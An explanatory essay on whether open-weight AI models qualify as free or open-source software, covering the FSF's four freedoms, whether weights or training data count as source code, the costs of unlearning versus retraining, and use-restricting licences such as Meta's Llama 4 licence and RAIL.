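# Open-weight AI models and the free-software definition: what "open" should mean for AI

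## The four freedoms, and what an AI release contains

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour when it runs. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models, which developers, journalists and legislators often call "open" or "open source". In software, those terms mean that users have a definite set of rights. Free-software organisations, model developers and lawmakers disagree about whether a file of weights gives users the same rights, and much of the disagreement goes back to one short text, the free software definition.

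### The free software definition

The American programmer Richard Stallman began the free software movement in 1983, and a year later he started work on GNU, an operating system that anyone could copy and change without asking permission. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which he set up in 1985, keeps the movement's definition. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free software if its users have four freedoms:

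- Freedom 0 is "the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose".
- Freedom 1 is the freedom "to study how the program works", and to "change it so it does your computing as you wish".
- Freedom 2 is "the freedom to redistribute copies so you can help others".
- Freedom 3 is "the freedom to distribute copies of your modified versions to others".

"Free" here means liberty, so a developer may charge for copies. The numbering starts at zero because the list, which had three entries around 1990, left out the right to run a program. When the movement noticed this, it put that right at the top, as the most basic, and kept the other numbers unchanged.

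Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation, including a business, run the program for whatever purpose they choose. It concerns permission, not what the program is able to do. A program that rejects certain inputs can still be free, because users with freedoms 1 and 3 can remove the restriction and distribute the modified version. But a program is nonfree, or "proprietary", if its users lack any one of the four freedoms.

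Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, the text of a program in a language that programmers can read. A compiler translates that text into an executable, the form that the computer runs. Stallman's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* describes the executable as a series of numbers, efficient for the machine but extremely hard for a human to understand. People who have only the executable can still run and copy it, so they keep freedoms 0 and 2, but permission to change it is of little use to them because they can't tell which numbers to change.

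A developer could publish something unreadable and call it source code. The GNU Project rules this out by defining source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in". The source code of a version is whatever form its developers edit, and deliberately scrambled text does not qualify. Users must also be able to exercise freedom 1 in practice. If a device runs only the manufacturer's version of a program, that program is nonfree even when its source code is public.

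The four freedoms are meant to give users control of their software. Stallman argues that if users do not control a program, its developer does, and through it has power over them. He considers that power unjust in itself and a standing temptation to spy on users or lock them in. Freedoms 0 and 1 give each user individual control, while freedoms 2 and 3 let users control the program as a group. Stallman uses this distinction to answer the objection that most people cannot program and will never exercise freedom 1. With group control, they can use changes made by people who can program.

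Stallman argues that developers who keep a program to themselves wrong nobody, since their duty applies to the copies they distribute. He also argues that doing one's computing on someone else's server has the same fault as running a nonfree program, because the operator decides what the software does and the user does not even have a copy. His example is an online translation service, but the argument also applies to a chatbot that runs on its maker's computers. By this standard, a model that people can download and run on their own computers starts with an advantage.

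### Free software and open source

The term "open source" is newer, and its inventors chose it partly to avoid this kind of moral argument. The Open Source Initiative (2006) traces it to a strategy session in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after the browser company Netscape announced that it would release its source code. The participants thought Netscape's practical, business-minded reasons would persuade more people than the philosophical and political label "free software" did. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit founded later that month, maintains the Open Source Definition and a list of licences that meet it.

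OSI adapted its definition from the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), the rules by which Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system, decides what may enter its main archive. Debian (1997) had adopted the guidelines after a month of discussion by e-mail. Bruce Perens, who drafted them and later co-founded OSI, removed the references to Debian for OSI's version.

The two camps ask for much the same things but give different reasons. For example, in the source code clause of *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), OSI requires the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program, which is nearly the FSF's wording. OSI's rationale is that programs cannot evolve unless people modify them and that it wants evolution to be easy, with no mention of users' power over their own computers.

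In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman accepts that "free software" and "open source" stand for "almost the same range of programs". As far as he knows, all released free source code would also qualify as open source, but some open-source programs are not free. The Open Watcom compiler, for instance, is open source, but the FSF counts it as nonfree because its licence does not let users make a modified version and keep it private.

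The reasons start to matter when the two tests give different results. Stallman describes a company that offers an excellent program without the freedoms. He writes that a pure open source enthusiast will be surprised that the closed method worked so well and ask for a copy, while a free software activist will turn the program down and support a free replacement. People face a similar choice when a powerful model is released with some of its parts missing. What users can already do with the model may be enough for someone who wants better software, but the missing parts are harder to justify to someone who wants control.

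### How training produces a model

A language model begins as a fairly short piece of code, called the architecture, that defines layers of simple calculating units and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights are random at the start, so the model produces gibberish.

Developers then collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. They filter it, remove duplicates, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training code then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. In symbols, if *p* is the probability the model gave to that token, training lowers the average of −log *p*. The code repeats this step many times on more text,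 and no programmer picks the value of any individual weight.

Pretraining is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Initial training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may reply with another question, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, because questions often follow questions in its training data. To get an assistant, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further from its existing weights. The simplest form of fine-tuning is the same next-token training on a much smaller set of curated dialogues, in which a user asks something and an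 assistant answers well. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they don't.

Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can also fine-tune a model on their own data, and people do this to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples they had generated with stronger models, whereas pretraining takes billions or trillions of examples.

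Retraining means starting again from random weights, which requires the data, the code and a great deal of computing power. A law firm that wants a model to draft better contracts can fine-tune it, but a publisher that wants a version that was not trained on its books needs a retrained model, because fine-tuning starts from weights that those books have already shaped.

### What developers publish and what they keep

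In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give a workable minimum for an open-weight model: the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. These are sufficient for using the model but don't show how it was made. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases, divides a complete release into 17 components. For most purposes, these reduce to seven.

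| Part | What it is | In a typical open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Code that lays out the network | Yes |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Yes |
| Inference code | Code that runs the trained model on new input | Yes |
| Data preparation code | Code that cleans, filters and formats the training data | No |
| Training code | Code that sets the weights | No |
| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | No |
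| Documentation | Technical report, test results, and summaries of the model and its data | In part |

Developers also tend to withhold intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at various points during training. Outsiders could use them to study how the model developed.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) provides evidence on the lower half of the table. It checked the official documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. It classed 27 of the releases as open-weight, and none of these gave access to training code or enough information to replicate the data. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to classify the releases, and they selected their sample rather than surveying the field. The results on individual criteria are more informative. Twenty-three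 of the 27 stated how much data went into the model, but only five met the criterion for explaining how the developer acquired it, and only two met the criterion for breaking it down by language. Developers do not always disclose more over time. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and the proportion drawn from each, but its later reports contain nothing equivalent.

Downloads have also shifted toward models that don't disclose their training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) examined downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that models with disclosed training data accounted for over 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. These figures measure downloads, which may not reflect what developers publish, and developers can disclose what data they used without releasing it.

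Some developers publish fully open releases, which contain the weights, the training code and the training data, under terms that do not restrict use. The research institute Ai2 releases its Olmo models with their full training data and checkpoints. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes an experiment that would not have been possible with the final weights alone. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and then observed how the model memorised or forgot it.

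### Which part is the source code?

The condition on freedoms 1 and 3 is easy to apply to ordinary software, because people write a program in one form and machines run it in another. A model's architecture and inference code are ordinary software in this sense, but the condition is hard to apply to its weights.

Model weights resemble an executable in some respects. Both are long series of numbers that a program generated from other material, and that a computer can process efficiently but a person can barely read. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* argues that if every executable copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanished, the contributor could recompile it from source at once, but if every copy of the Llama weights vanished, nobody could rebuild them without the data and the code. The security expert Bruce Schneier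 likewise argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that a neural network's training data is its source code.

But the FSF's test is which form a developer prefers to change, and developers who want to alter a finished model rarely go back to the data. They fine-tune the weights instead. Recompiling a program is usually quick and cheap, while retraining a leading model is very expensive, so the analogy between training and compiling is weak for a user who wants to change a model and rebuild it. *The Model Openness Framework* avoids the comparison by classifying weights as data, rather than as source or executable code.

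The free software definition is hard to apply to AI models partly because it was written for ordinary programs, where the source code is enough both to change a program and to rebuild it from scratch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people need a model's weights to repurpose it, and its training data and code to reproduce it. The definition doesn't address cases where a user receives the means to do one but not the other.

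## Whether weights count as source code

To say what a model's source code is, one must first decide whether the model is software. A file of weights contains no instructions. The inference code reads the weights and does the calculations, so one could class weights as data, like the fonts, maps and pictures that other programs load. If weights are only data, perhaps the free software definition does not apply to them, and a developer could call a chatbot free software because its inference code is free.

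### Software or data

In 2023, during a discussion among the developers of GNU Emacs, a text editor, about connecting it to language models, a participant asked whether the FSF would consider the models "just data" or more like object code, the output of a compiler. Stallman replied tentatively that the exact category is not crucial. He was certain that models help control the system's behaviour, so he thought developers should release them under a free licence.

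This follows from the purpose of the four freedoms. If they exist to give users control of their computing, they have to cover whatever controls that computing, regardless of file type. The Debian policy discussion *Explain why freedom matters here* includes the example of software that helps moderate comments on a website. The decision about each comment depends on the model, and a sex-positive community will want very different decisions from a site for children. Neither can get the decisions it wants by editing the code around the model.

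Stallman's answer settles only which licence developers should put on the weights, not whether they must publish anything else with them.

Whether weights count as code or data can affect whether a free operating system will distribute them. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, the Debian contributor smcv (2025) explains that Debian is unusual in applying its guidelines to everything it distributes, while many other projects apply theirs only to executable code. The game Alien Arena, for example, has a free engine, but its textures and models come under terms that Debian does not accept. Debian therefore keeps the engine in "contrib", a section outside its main archive, and the artwork in "non-free", while Fedora and Mageia put both in their equivalents of the main archive. A distribution with a rule like Fedora's might accept free inference code with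 restricted weights if its packagers regarded the weights as data. Debian has held three votes that bear on the point, in 2004 and 2006, and as smcv reads them, its guidelines cover all works, executable or not, so calling weights data would not exempt them.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some members compare weights to a program's artwork. They argue that open-source licences never required icons and similar assets to be open, only that users could substitute their own, so open inference code is enough to make an AI system open source. But changing a chatbot's weights changes its answers, while a program with new icons still does the same things. I think Stallman's point about control defeats the comparison, even if these members are right about the licences.

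### The argument from the preferred form

If weights do fall under the definition, the condition on freedoms 1 and 3 applies to them, and users need the source. The case that the weights are themselves the source runs as follows:

1. The source code of a work is the form in which people prefer to modify it.
2. People who modify a finished model do so by changing its weights.
3. So the weights are the model's source code, and a developer who releases them under a free licence, with code to run them, has done enough.

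The sides in this debate agree on the first premise, which defines source code. The essay *What is source code?* takes this definition from the GNU General Public License, the FSF's best-known licence, and argues that it should make sense for every category of software, not only for programs. The definition doesn't require that a person wrote the source or can read it.

Suppose a free software distribution includes a photograph as a desktop background. The image file, or the camera's raw file if the photographer kept it, is the source, because people edit that file to change the picture and nobody can ship the scene it came from. Weights seem similar, since a machine produced them from other material and people then modify them directly. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can see what is in a photograph by looking at it, and because training data, unlike a scene, is a set of files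 that somebody could copy.

The second premise describes ordinary practice well. Developers who have all the data also fine-tune, so people don't do it only because the data is withheld. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 made a family of fully open models. Ai2 trained a base model and then developed several variants from its weights, rather than starting each from random weights. The variants include Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

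Before that point, however, developers work on the data and the training code. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours to develop, excluding synthetic data generation. A GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour. Experiments and failed runs accounted for 82% of the total, and much of this was trial and error with training settings and mixtures of data. If the source is the form developers edit, then for Olmo 3 it was the data and the training code as well as the weights.

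So the weak step is the one from the second premise to the conclusion, because it assumes that one form is preferred for every change. This is roughly true of a program, where a programmer edits the same text to correct a spelling mistake or remove a feature. With a model, the preferred form depends on the change. A law firm that wants the model to write better contracts would prefer to have the weights, while a publisher that wants its books left out would prefer the training data.

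### Training data and the Linux kernel

An opponent could accept all this and conclude that the training data is the real source. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* rejects that as a misunderstanding, and compares language models with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, and developers can read it, change it and reliably rebuild the executable from it. A language model acquires its behaviour during training, often in ways nobody can predict or explain, and even its creators find it hard to get the same result by repeating the training.

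A contributor to the OSI forum thread *Training data access* argues that source code describes a program in full detail and is a form of the program itself, while training data is separate from the model. A model's calculations are exactly defined and stay the same whether or not anyone knows what it was trained on, and knowing the data leaves most of a complex model's logic obscure. Editing the data also doesn't change the model the way editing source code changes a program. The contributor also worries that everyone who redistributed the model as open source would have to supply a possibly enormous dataset, since a link to someone else's copy could stop working.

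These are good reasons to doubt that training data does everything source code does, but much weaker reasons to think that weights do. Nobody wrote the weights by hand either, and nobody can read them, so they fail the first two parts of the kernel comparison as badly as the data does. The third part, reliable rebuilding, matters less than it may seem, because the publisher needs only a comparable model trained without its books, not a bit-for-bit copy of the original.

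OSI's list of what people need to modify an AI system includes more than the weights. It also includes the software that prepared the data, the training software, and whatever training data the developer can legally share. OSI expects some users to remove the non-public data and train a new system. The kernel comparison therefore supports only the narrower claim that a release can lack some of its training data and still count as open source.

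### Allbery's objection

The fullest reply from the free software side came in May 2025, during a debate over a proposed Debian vote on AI models. In a message to a Debian mailing list, *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Russ Allbery (2025) writes that he has read the arguments that weights are source and finds none of them convincing. He thinks weights are clearly enough for some of the modifications people want to make, but doubts that they are enough for all of them.

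His larger complaint is that weights serve none of the other purposes of source. He cannot analyse them to learn how the developers built the model or what choices they made in labelling the data. His own definition of source code starts with the preferred-form test and adds that source should be open to audit and should show people, or their tools, how the software was built. He also thinks deliberate tampering is far harder to find without the data.

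Allbery calls this definition personal and expansive, and a defender of weights can fairly answer that he has changed the test, since the GNU Project's definition doesn't include audits. But freedom 1 covers studying a program as well as changing it. With ordinary software, the preferred-form test secured both, because programmers edit the same text they read to understand the program. Weights are unusual because they can be good for editing and poor for studying, so a test based only on editing leaves out half of the freedom it was meant to protect.

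Allbery accepts an awkward consequence of his view, which is that some lawful, harmless and useful models are not free software. He thinks training a program to recognise cats from other people's photographs is probably fair use, whatever the licences on the photographs. But he does not think the program can be free software unless the photographers consent, because otherwise nobody could redistribute the labelled pictures under free terms, and the program would lack its source. He compares it to a useful program that contains one chunk of proprietary code.

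### Lost data and expensive models

When the developer has not kept the training data, the weights seem to pass the preferred-form test, because no other form exists and the user can do everything the developer can. This does not persuade Allbery, who thinks source should mean "more than a theoretically even footing with upstream" (the original developer).

An example from ordinary software gives him some support. If a company lost a program's source code and its engineers patched the executable directly, the GNU Project's wording, read literally, would make the executable the source of the patched version. Few programmers would be happy with that as source code. A rule that excuses missing data would also reward developers for deleting it. But refusing to distribute a model whose data no longer exists anywhere doesn't help users, except perhaps by giving the next developer a reason to keep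 their data.

Another problem arises when the training data exists but nobody else can afford to use it. Allbery grants that the volume of data poses serious practical problems, but he does not think they excuse leaving it out. The cost objection is strongest for leading systems and much weaker for small ones. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model that its developers trained from scratch on RTX 5090 gaming graphics cards in about 22,500 GPU-hours, for less than $5,090.

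The high cost of retraining a model also limits how many people will do it, but it doesn't make the data less useful to those who do. Stallman's point about group control applies here too, since a university or company could retrain a model and share the result.

### Removing one body of text

Suppose a publisher wants its books removed from Olmo 3 32B Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model. The publisher can fine-tune the released weights to suppress the books, a method researchers call unlearning, or delete the books from the training data and retrain the model.

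Morrison and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter base took 1,120,912 GPU-hours and turning it into the Instruct model took another 7,128. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training the base, took about 1.05 million. An unlearning run might need far less than 7,128 GPU-hours, so that figure can serve as a generous fine-tuning budget. Retraining requires repeating both the base training and the Instruct training, for a total of 1,128,040 GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues price an hour on one of these GPUs at $2.

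| | Fine-tuning the weights | Retraining without the books |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Weights and the books | Training data, code and the recipe for every stage |
| GPU-hours | 7,128 at most | 1,128,040 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | About $14,000 | About $2.26 million |
| Time on 8 chips | 37 days | 16 years |
| Time on 1,024 chips | 7 hours | 46 days |
| Result | The model reveals less of the books, but traces may remain | The model has never read the copies that were deleted |

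Retraining costs about 158 times as much. The times assume that work spreads perfectly over the chips, which it doesn't. Ai2 needed $2.75 million and about 56 days on 1,024 chips for its Think version, including crashes, evaluations and repeated runs. Even so, the publisher would avoid most of what Ai2 spent, because the experiments that produced the recipe are already done.

Intermediate checkpoints could in principle save more, because the publisher could resume from the last one before the first of its books appeared. If *n* passages fall at random points in a training run, the first comes on average 1/(*n* + 1) of the way through. That saves half the run for one passage but only about 1% for 99, so checkpoints would hardly help with many books.

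Retraining without the data to be forgotten costs more than fine-tuning, but it produces a model that the data never influenced. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) defines the goal of unlearning as a model whose outputs approximate those of this retrained model. *Nullify* (2026) calls retraining the gold standard, but impractical for large language models because it is expensive and requires the complete training data. Researchers therefore treat fine-tuning as a substitute and judge it by how close it comes to retraining.

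Unlearning does not yet come very close to producing a model that never saw the removed material. *Hubble* (2025) pretrained some models on ordinary data and others on the same kind of data with extra passages inserted, so the ordinary models show how a model behaves if it has never seen the passages. It then tested three unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion parameters that had seen them. None matched the ordinary model on the passages while preserving the model's performance on everything else. This evidence is unusually direct because most tests of unlearning try to remove material that a model learned in fine-tuning.

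That difference matters for the publisher, whose books were in the pretraining data. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested eight unlearning methods on models that handle both images and text. The models lost pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. Some methods barely removed anything, and others made the model collapse.

Information that unlearning hides can also come back. *BLUR* (2025) took models that had gone through unlearning and trained them a little further on other text. With all three methods tested, the answers moved back towards the forgotten ones. Text on a related subject had the larger effect, which might partly reflect new learning. But even Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, brought a marginal recovery. It contains nothing about the subject, so some of the information must still have been in the weights.

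Retraining also has limits, because it removes only what the publisher can find. Quotations in reviews or summaries on other websites will stay unless someone deletes those too. The publisher can search for them because Ai2 publishes the text that Olmo 3 learned from. Fine-tuning may be enough if the aim is only to stop a chatbot from reciting a book, but it cannot satisfy an author who objects to the book having shaped the model at all.

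The training data can help even someone who only fine-tunes a model. Unlearning methods often use a sample of the data the model should retain, so that it does not lose other abilities. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* notes that the full set of such data is often unobtainable, and instead uses related texts and general material such as Wikipedia articles.

### What researchers do with weights and with data

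Freedom 1 also covers studying a model, and the access this requires depends on the research question. Michaelov and colleagues used reasoning rather than experiment to work out what access each common aim of language-model research needs. They conclude that a closed model is enough to prove that some system can do a task, or to produce a solution that people can check. It is a poor basis for most other claims because the provider may change it without notice. Between March and June 2023, for example, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%.

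A downloaded copy of a model's weights stays the same, and it lets researchers see the probability of every possible next word. In one example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. A researcher can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", which reveals more about its knowledge of the physical world than its most probable answer alone. They judge weights sufficient for measuring and comparing models, but only sometimes sufficient for explaining a model's inner workings, because questions about the effect of training data often require the data, the checkpoints or both. Without the data, a researcher may also be unable to tell whether a model solved a test or was trained on the answers.

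The Olmo experiment that the Open Source Initiative cites is of this last kind. Its description fits *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote passages about invented people and places, such as a government of Mars, so that the facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data. They then took Olmo checkpoints from early, middle and late in pretraining and resumed training on the original data with the passages inserted. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, some appeared ten times in different words, and some appeared only once. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the right words in 1,800 test sentences.

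The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank again. The model seems to learn a fact by accumulating small gains faster than it loses them. The loss followed a regular pattern. If *R* is the share of the gain that remains, then between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ after the last peak

*R* falls by about *a* · log(*t*₂/*t*₁),

so each doubling of the time costs the same share. In the middle checkpoint, the constant *a* for exact recall was 0.25 when the passage had appeared in identical words and 0.21 when the wording had varied, which means that the model forgot repeated text faster. Later checkpoints were no better than earlier ones at picking up a new fact, though a model with 7 billion parameters was better than one with 1 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that a fact which turns up too rarely may never stick, because the model forgets it between exposures.

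Someone with only the final weights could fine-tune invented facts into a model and watch the model forget them, but could not compare stages of pretraining or keep the rest of the training unchanged. Chang and colleagues chose Olmo because Ai2 had published the checkpoints, the internal state of the training program and the order of the data. They continued existing runs for a couple of thousand steps instead of retraining from scratch, so the data was useful to people who did not have to pay for a full training run.

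Tracing an answer to its origins takes even less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches an Olmo model's training data for word-for-word matches with the model's answer. For the largest model it covers, that data is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool looks up phrases in an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. For each point in the answer, it finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these runs and shows up to ten source documents for each. On 98 real conversations, a search took 4.46 seconds on average.

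In one case, Olmo generated the statement that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found documents with the same words, often with a link to the original web page. In another, a line of arithmetic in the solution to a competition problem appeared word for word in the training data. Studying the weights could not establish that match as simply.

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the answer. The tool also misses sources that differ in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code after renaming the variables. It did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each renamed variable broke the match.

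Finding few matches can also be informative. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same approach on moral judgements by an Olmo model in several languages, and found little verbatim overlap with the training data. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its final decisions. The model was evidently not copying its verdicts word for word, although it could still have learned them from many pages that expressed the same view differently. The forum contributor who doubted that training data explains a model's logic is right on that point, because the data can show what a model had the opportunity to learn but not how it combines what it learned.

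### What users of open weights want

Researchers may want the data, but most people who download models are not researchers. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, covering March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, chose heavily discussed ones on relevant topics, and analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments in depth. One researcher coded the material, and the team discussed the coding at regular meetings.

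They found a split between what they call purists and pragmatists. One group of purists holds that open source AI must come with the data and code needed to rebuild it. A member complained that no research paper had been replicable since the one that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The pragmatists care about what a release lets them do. They cannot afford to retrain a model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with the weights. They value a model that keeps private data on their own machine, does not change overnight, and can be fine-tuned however they like. One member estimated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider.

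This is good evidence that weights alone give people a good deal of control, but weaker evidence about whether weights count as source code. Lee and colleagues studied a forum for running models at home, so its members were likely to value the part they can run, and the busiest threads may not represent even them. Users also can't afford to retrain a model, but we can't infer from that what they would ask of somebody who could.

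The forum's habits suggest that sharing more than the weights can help a group. When a member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and explained the training method, others asked for larger and smaller versions. The author lacked the computing power, so several members contributed theirs and trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They could do so because fine-tuning is cheap and because the author had shared the method as well as the model.

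## Licences that restrict how a model may be used

The pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA want to do whatever they like with a model on their own machines. Having the weights makes this possible, but the licence may not allow it. Many developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain purposes, users or scales of use. These use restrictions conflict with freedom 0, however much else the developer has released.

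### Why freedom 0 has no exceptions

In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman argues against even a licence clause that forbids torture, because he thinks it would not work. Developers enforce licences through the state, and a state that wants to torture people will ignore them. US courts have dismissed torture victims' suits against the government on the ground that their treatment is a national security secret, and he expects a software developer's suit to end the same way. A clause against fraud would be pointless because fraud is already a crime, and freedom 0 doesn't exempt anyone from the law.

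Other clauses would ban things that many people consider legitimate. The animal rights group PETA once proposed a licence that forbade using software to cause pain to vertebrates. Stallman would reject it because he supports medical experiments on animals. He would also reject a ban on military use. He is not a pacifist, and he has backed efforts to persuade armies to adopt free software, which they can check for back doors. A free operating system contains hundreds of components by different people. If each had its own list of banned purposes, users would have to read many licences before starting any task, and Stallman expects most would turn to proprietary systems.

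He also thinks use restrictions are wrong in principle. He compares them to selling pens on condition that customers write only certain things. In his view, nobody should accept a company having that power, even though some people will use a pen to order the torture of a dissident. Developers may still influence what people do with their software by choosing which features to build.

The GNU Project's reasoning about programs that reject certain inputs also applies to AI models, which developers commonly train to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. These refusals don't conflict with freedom 0 as long as users may remove them by fine-tuning. If the licence forbids users to remove them, the model is nonfree.

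The sixth point of the Open Source Definition likewise says that a licence may not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The fifth point forbids discrimination against persons or groups. The reasons the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives are practical. It wanted businesses to join in and the widest possible range of people to contribute. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, gave a more general reason in 2023, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*: "you can't know beforehand what can happen in the future, good or bad."

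### Meta's Llama licence

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the Llama 4 models without paying, subject to conditions. The best-known condition requires a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. Because only that month counts, a start-up that grows past the threshold later keeps its rights to that version. The clause therefore affects only companies that were already that large, which are the ones best able to compete with Meta. Llama 2 had the same threshold, and the licensing analyst Stephen O'Grady asked people to imagine that Linux "was open source unless you worked at Facebook".

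Users must also follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forms part of the licence. Much of the policy forbids acts that are already crimes almost everywhere, such as fraud and human trafficking. It also forbids some lawful activities, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. Users are also forbidden to remove safety measures or "to enable functionality disabled by Meta", so somebody who fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing certain requests breaks the licence even if their purpose is innocent.

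Under the policy, Meta also grants no licence for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies based there. People in the EU may still use a product that someone else has built on such a model. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, Meta's reason was "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the EU's AI Act.

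Some less conspicuous terms also conflict with the free software definition:

- Users must comply with trade laws as a condition of the licence. The GNU Project does not allow this, because it would extend one government's export controls to people outside its jurisdiction. OSI lets a licence warn users about export controls but not incorporate them.
- Anyone who sues Meta on the ground that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence on the day they file. A publisher that used Llama would have to give it up before going to court over its books. The GNU Project requires a licence to be irrevocable for users who do nothing wrong, and defending one's own copyright is hardly wrongdoing.
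- Meta keeps the policy on its website and refers users to the most recent copy there. If that allows Meta to lengthen the list after people have downloaded the model, it is a power to add restrictions retroactively, which also makes a licence nonfree.

Some changes to the terms have made them less strict. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024), a line-by-line comparison by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, shows that Meta dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other models. Under the Llama 4 licence, people may train a model on Llama's output, but if they distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama".

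The FSF published its evaluation of the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025. It reviewed the licence because Meta was presenting it as giving users a degree of software freedom. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), the FSF concludes that the licence is not a free software licence and tells people not to use it or any software released under it. The FSF argues that the licence denies users their freedom, and that Meta uses it to claim powers that only democratically elected governments should exercise, through laws. It adds that the licence does not address the software freedom problems particular to machine learning. The Open Source Initiative agrees in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It finds that the licence fails freedom 0 and the fifth and sixth points of the Open Source Definition, so nobody needs a special definition of open source AI to reject it.

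The FSF's point about legislation is strongest against licence terms that ban lawful conduct. Meta can ban the use of its models in power stations by adding a line to its terms, whereas a parliament would have to debate such a ban, and voters could replace that parliament.

Some developers take a standard permissive licence and add a condition for large users. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2, released in 2025, is the MIT licence plus one requirement that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the model's name. This is much milder than Meta's threshold because a large company can comply without asking permission, but it still treats large users differently from small ones. A licence that demanded payment above the threshold would be nonfree, since the GNU Project holds that making some users pay to exercise the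 freedoms amounts to not granting them.

Other developers are far stricter than Meta. The licence for LG's EXAONE models prohibits commercial use, as Bainbridge (2025) pointed out in comments to a Debian developer. In the licence, LG also claims ownership of every derived model and of the text that users generate.

### Responsible AI Licences

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are templates that any developer can adopt, whereas Meta wrote its licence for its own models. A volunteer group, also called Responsible AI Licenses, promotes the templates as a way for developers to prevent "irresponsible and harmful applications" of their work. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, adapted one influential version, Open RAIL-M, from the licence for its multilingual language model BLOOM. Open RAIL-M lets people use, modify and redistribute a model for free, but an attachment prohibits 13 kinds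 of use, including harassment, discrimination against protected groups, and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights.

The bans differ from Meta's, and a use that breaks one licence may be fine under the other.

| Use | Llama 4 | BigScience Open RAIL-M |
|---|---|---|
| A company that already has a billion users adds the model to its app | Needs Meta's permission | No clause against it |
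| An army plans its supply routes | Forbidden | No clause against it |
| A licensed doctor has the model interpret test results | No clause against it | Forbidden |
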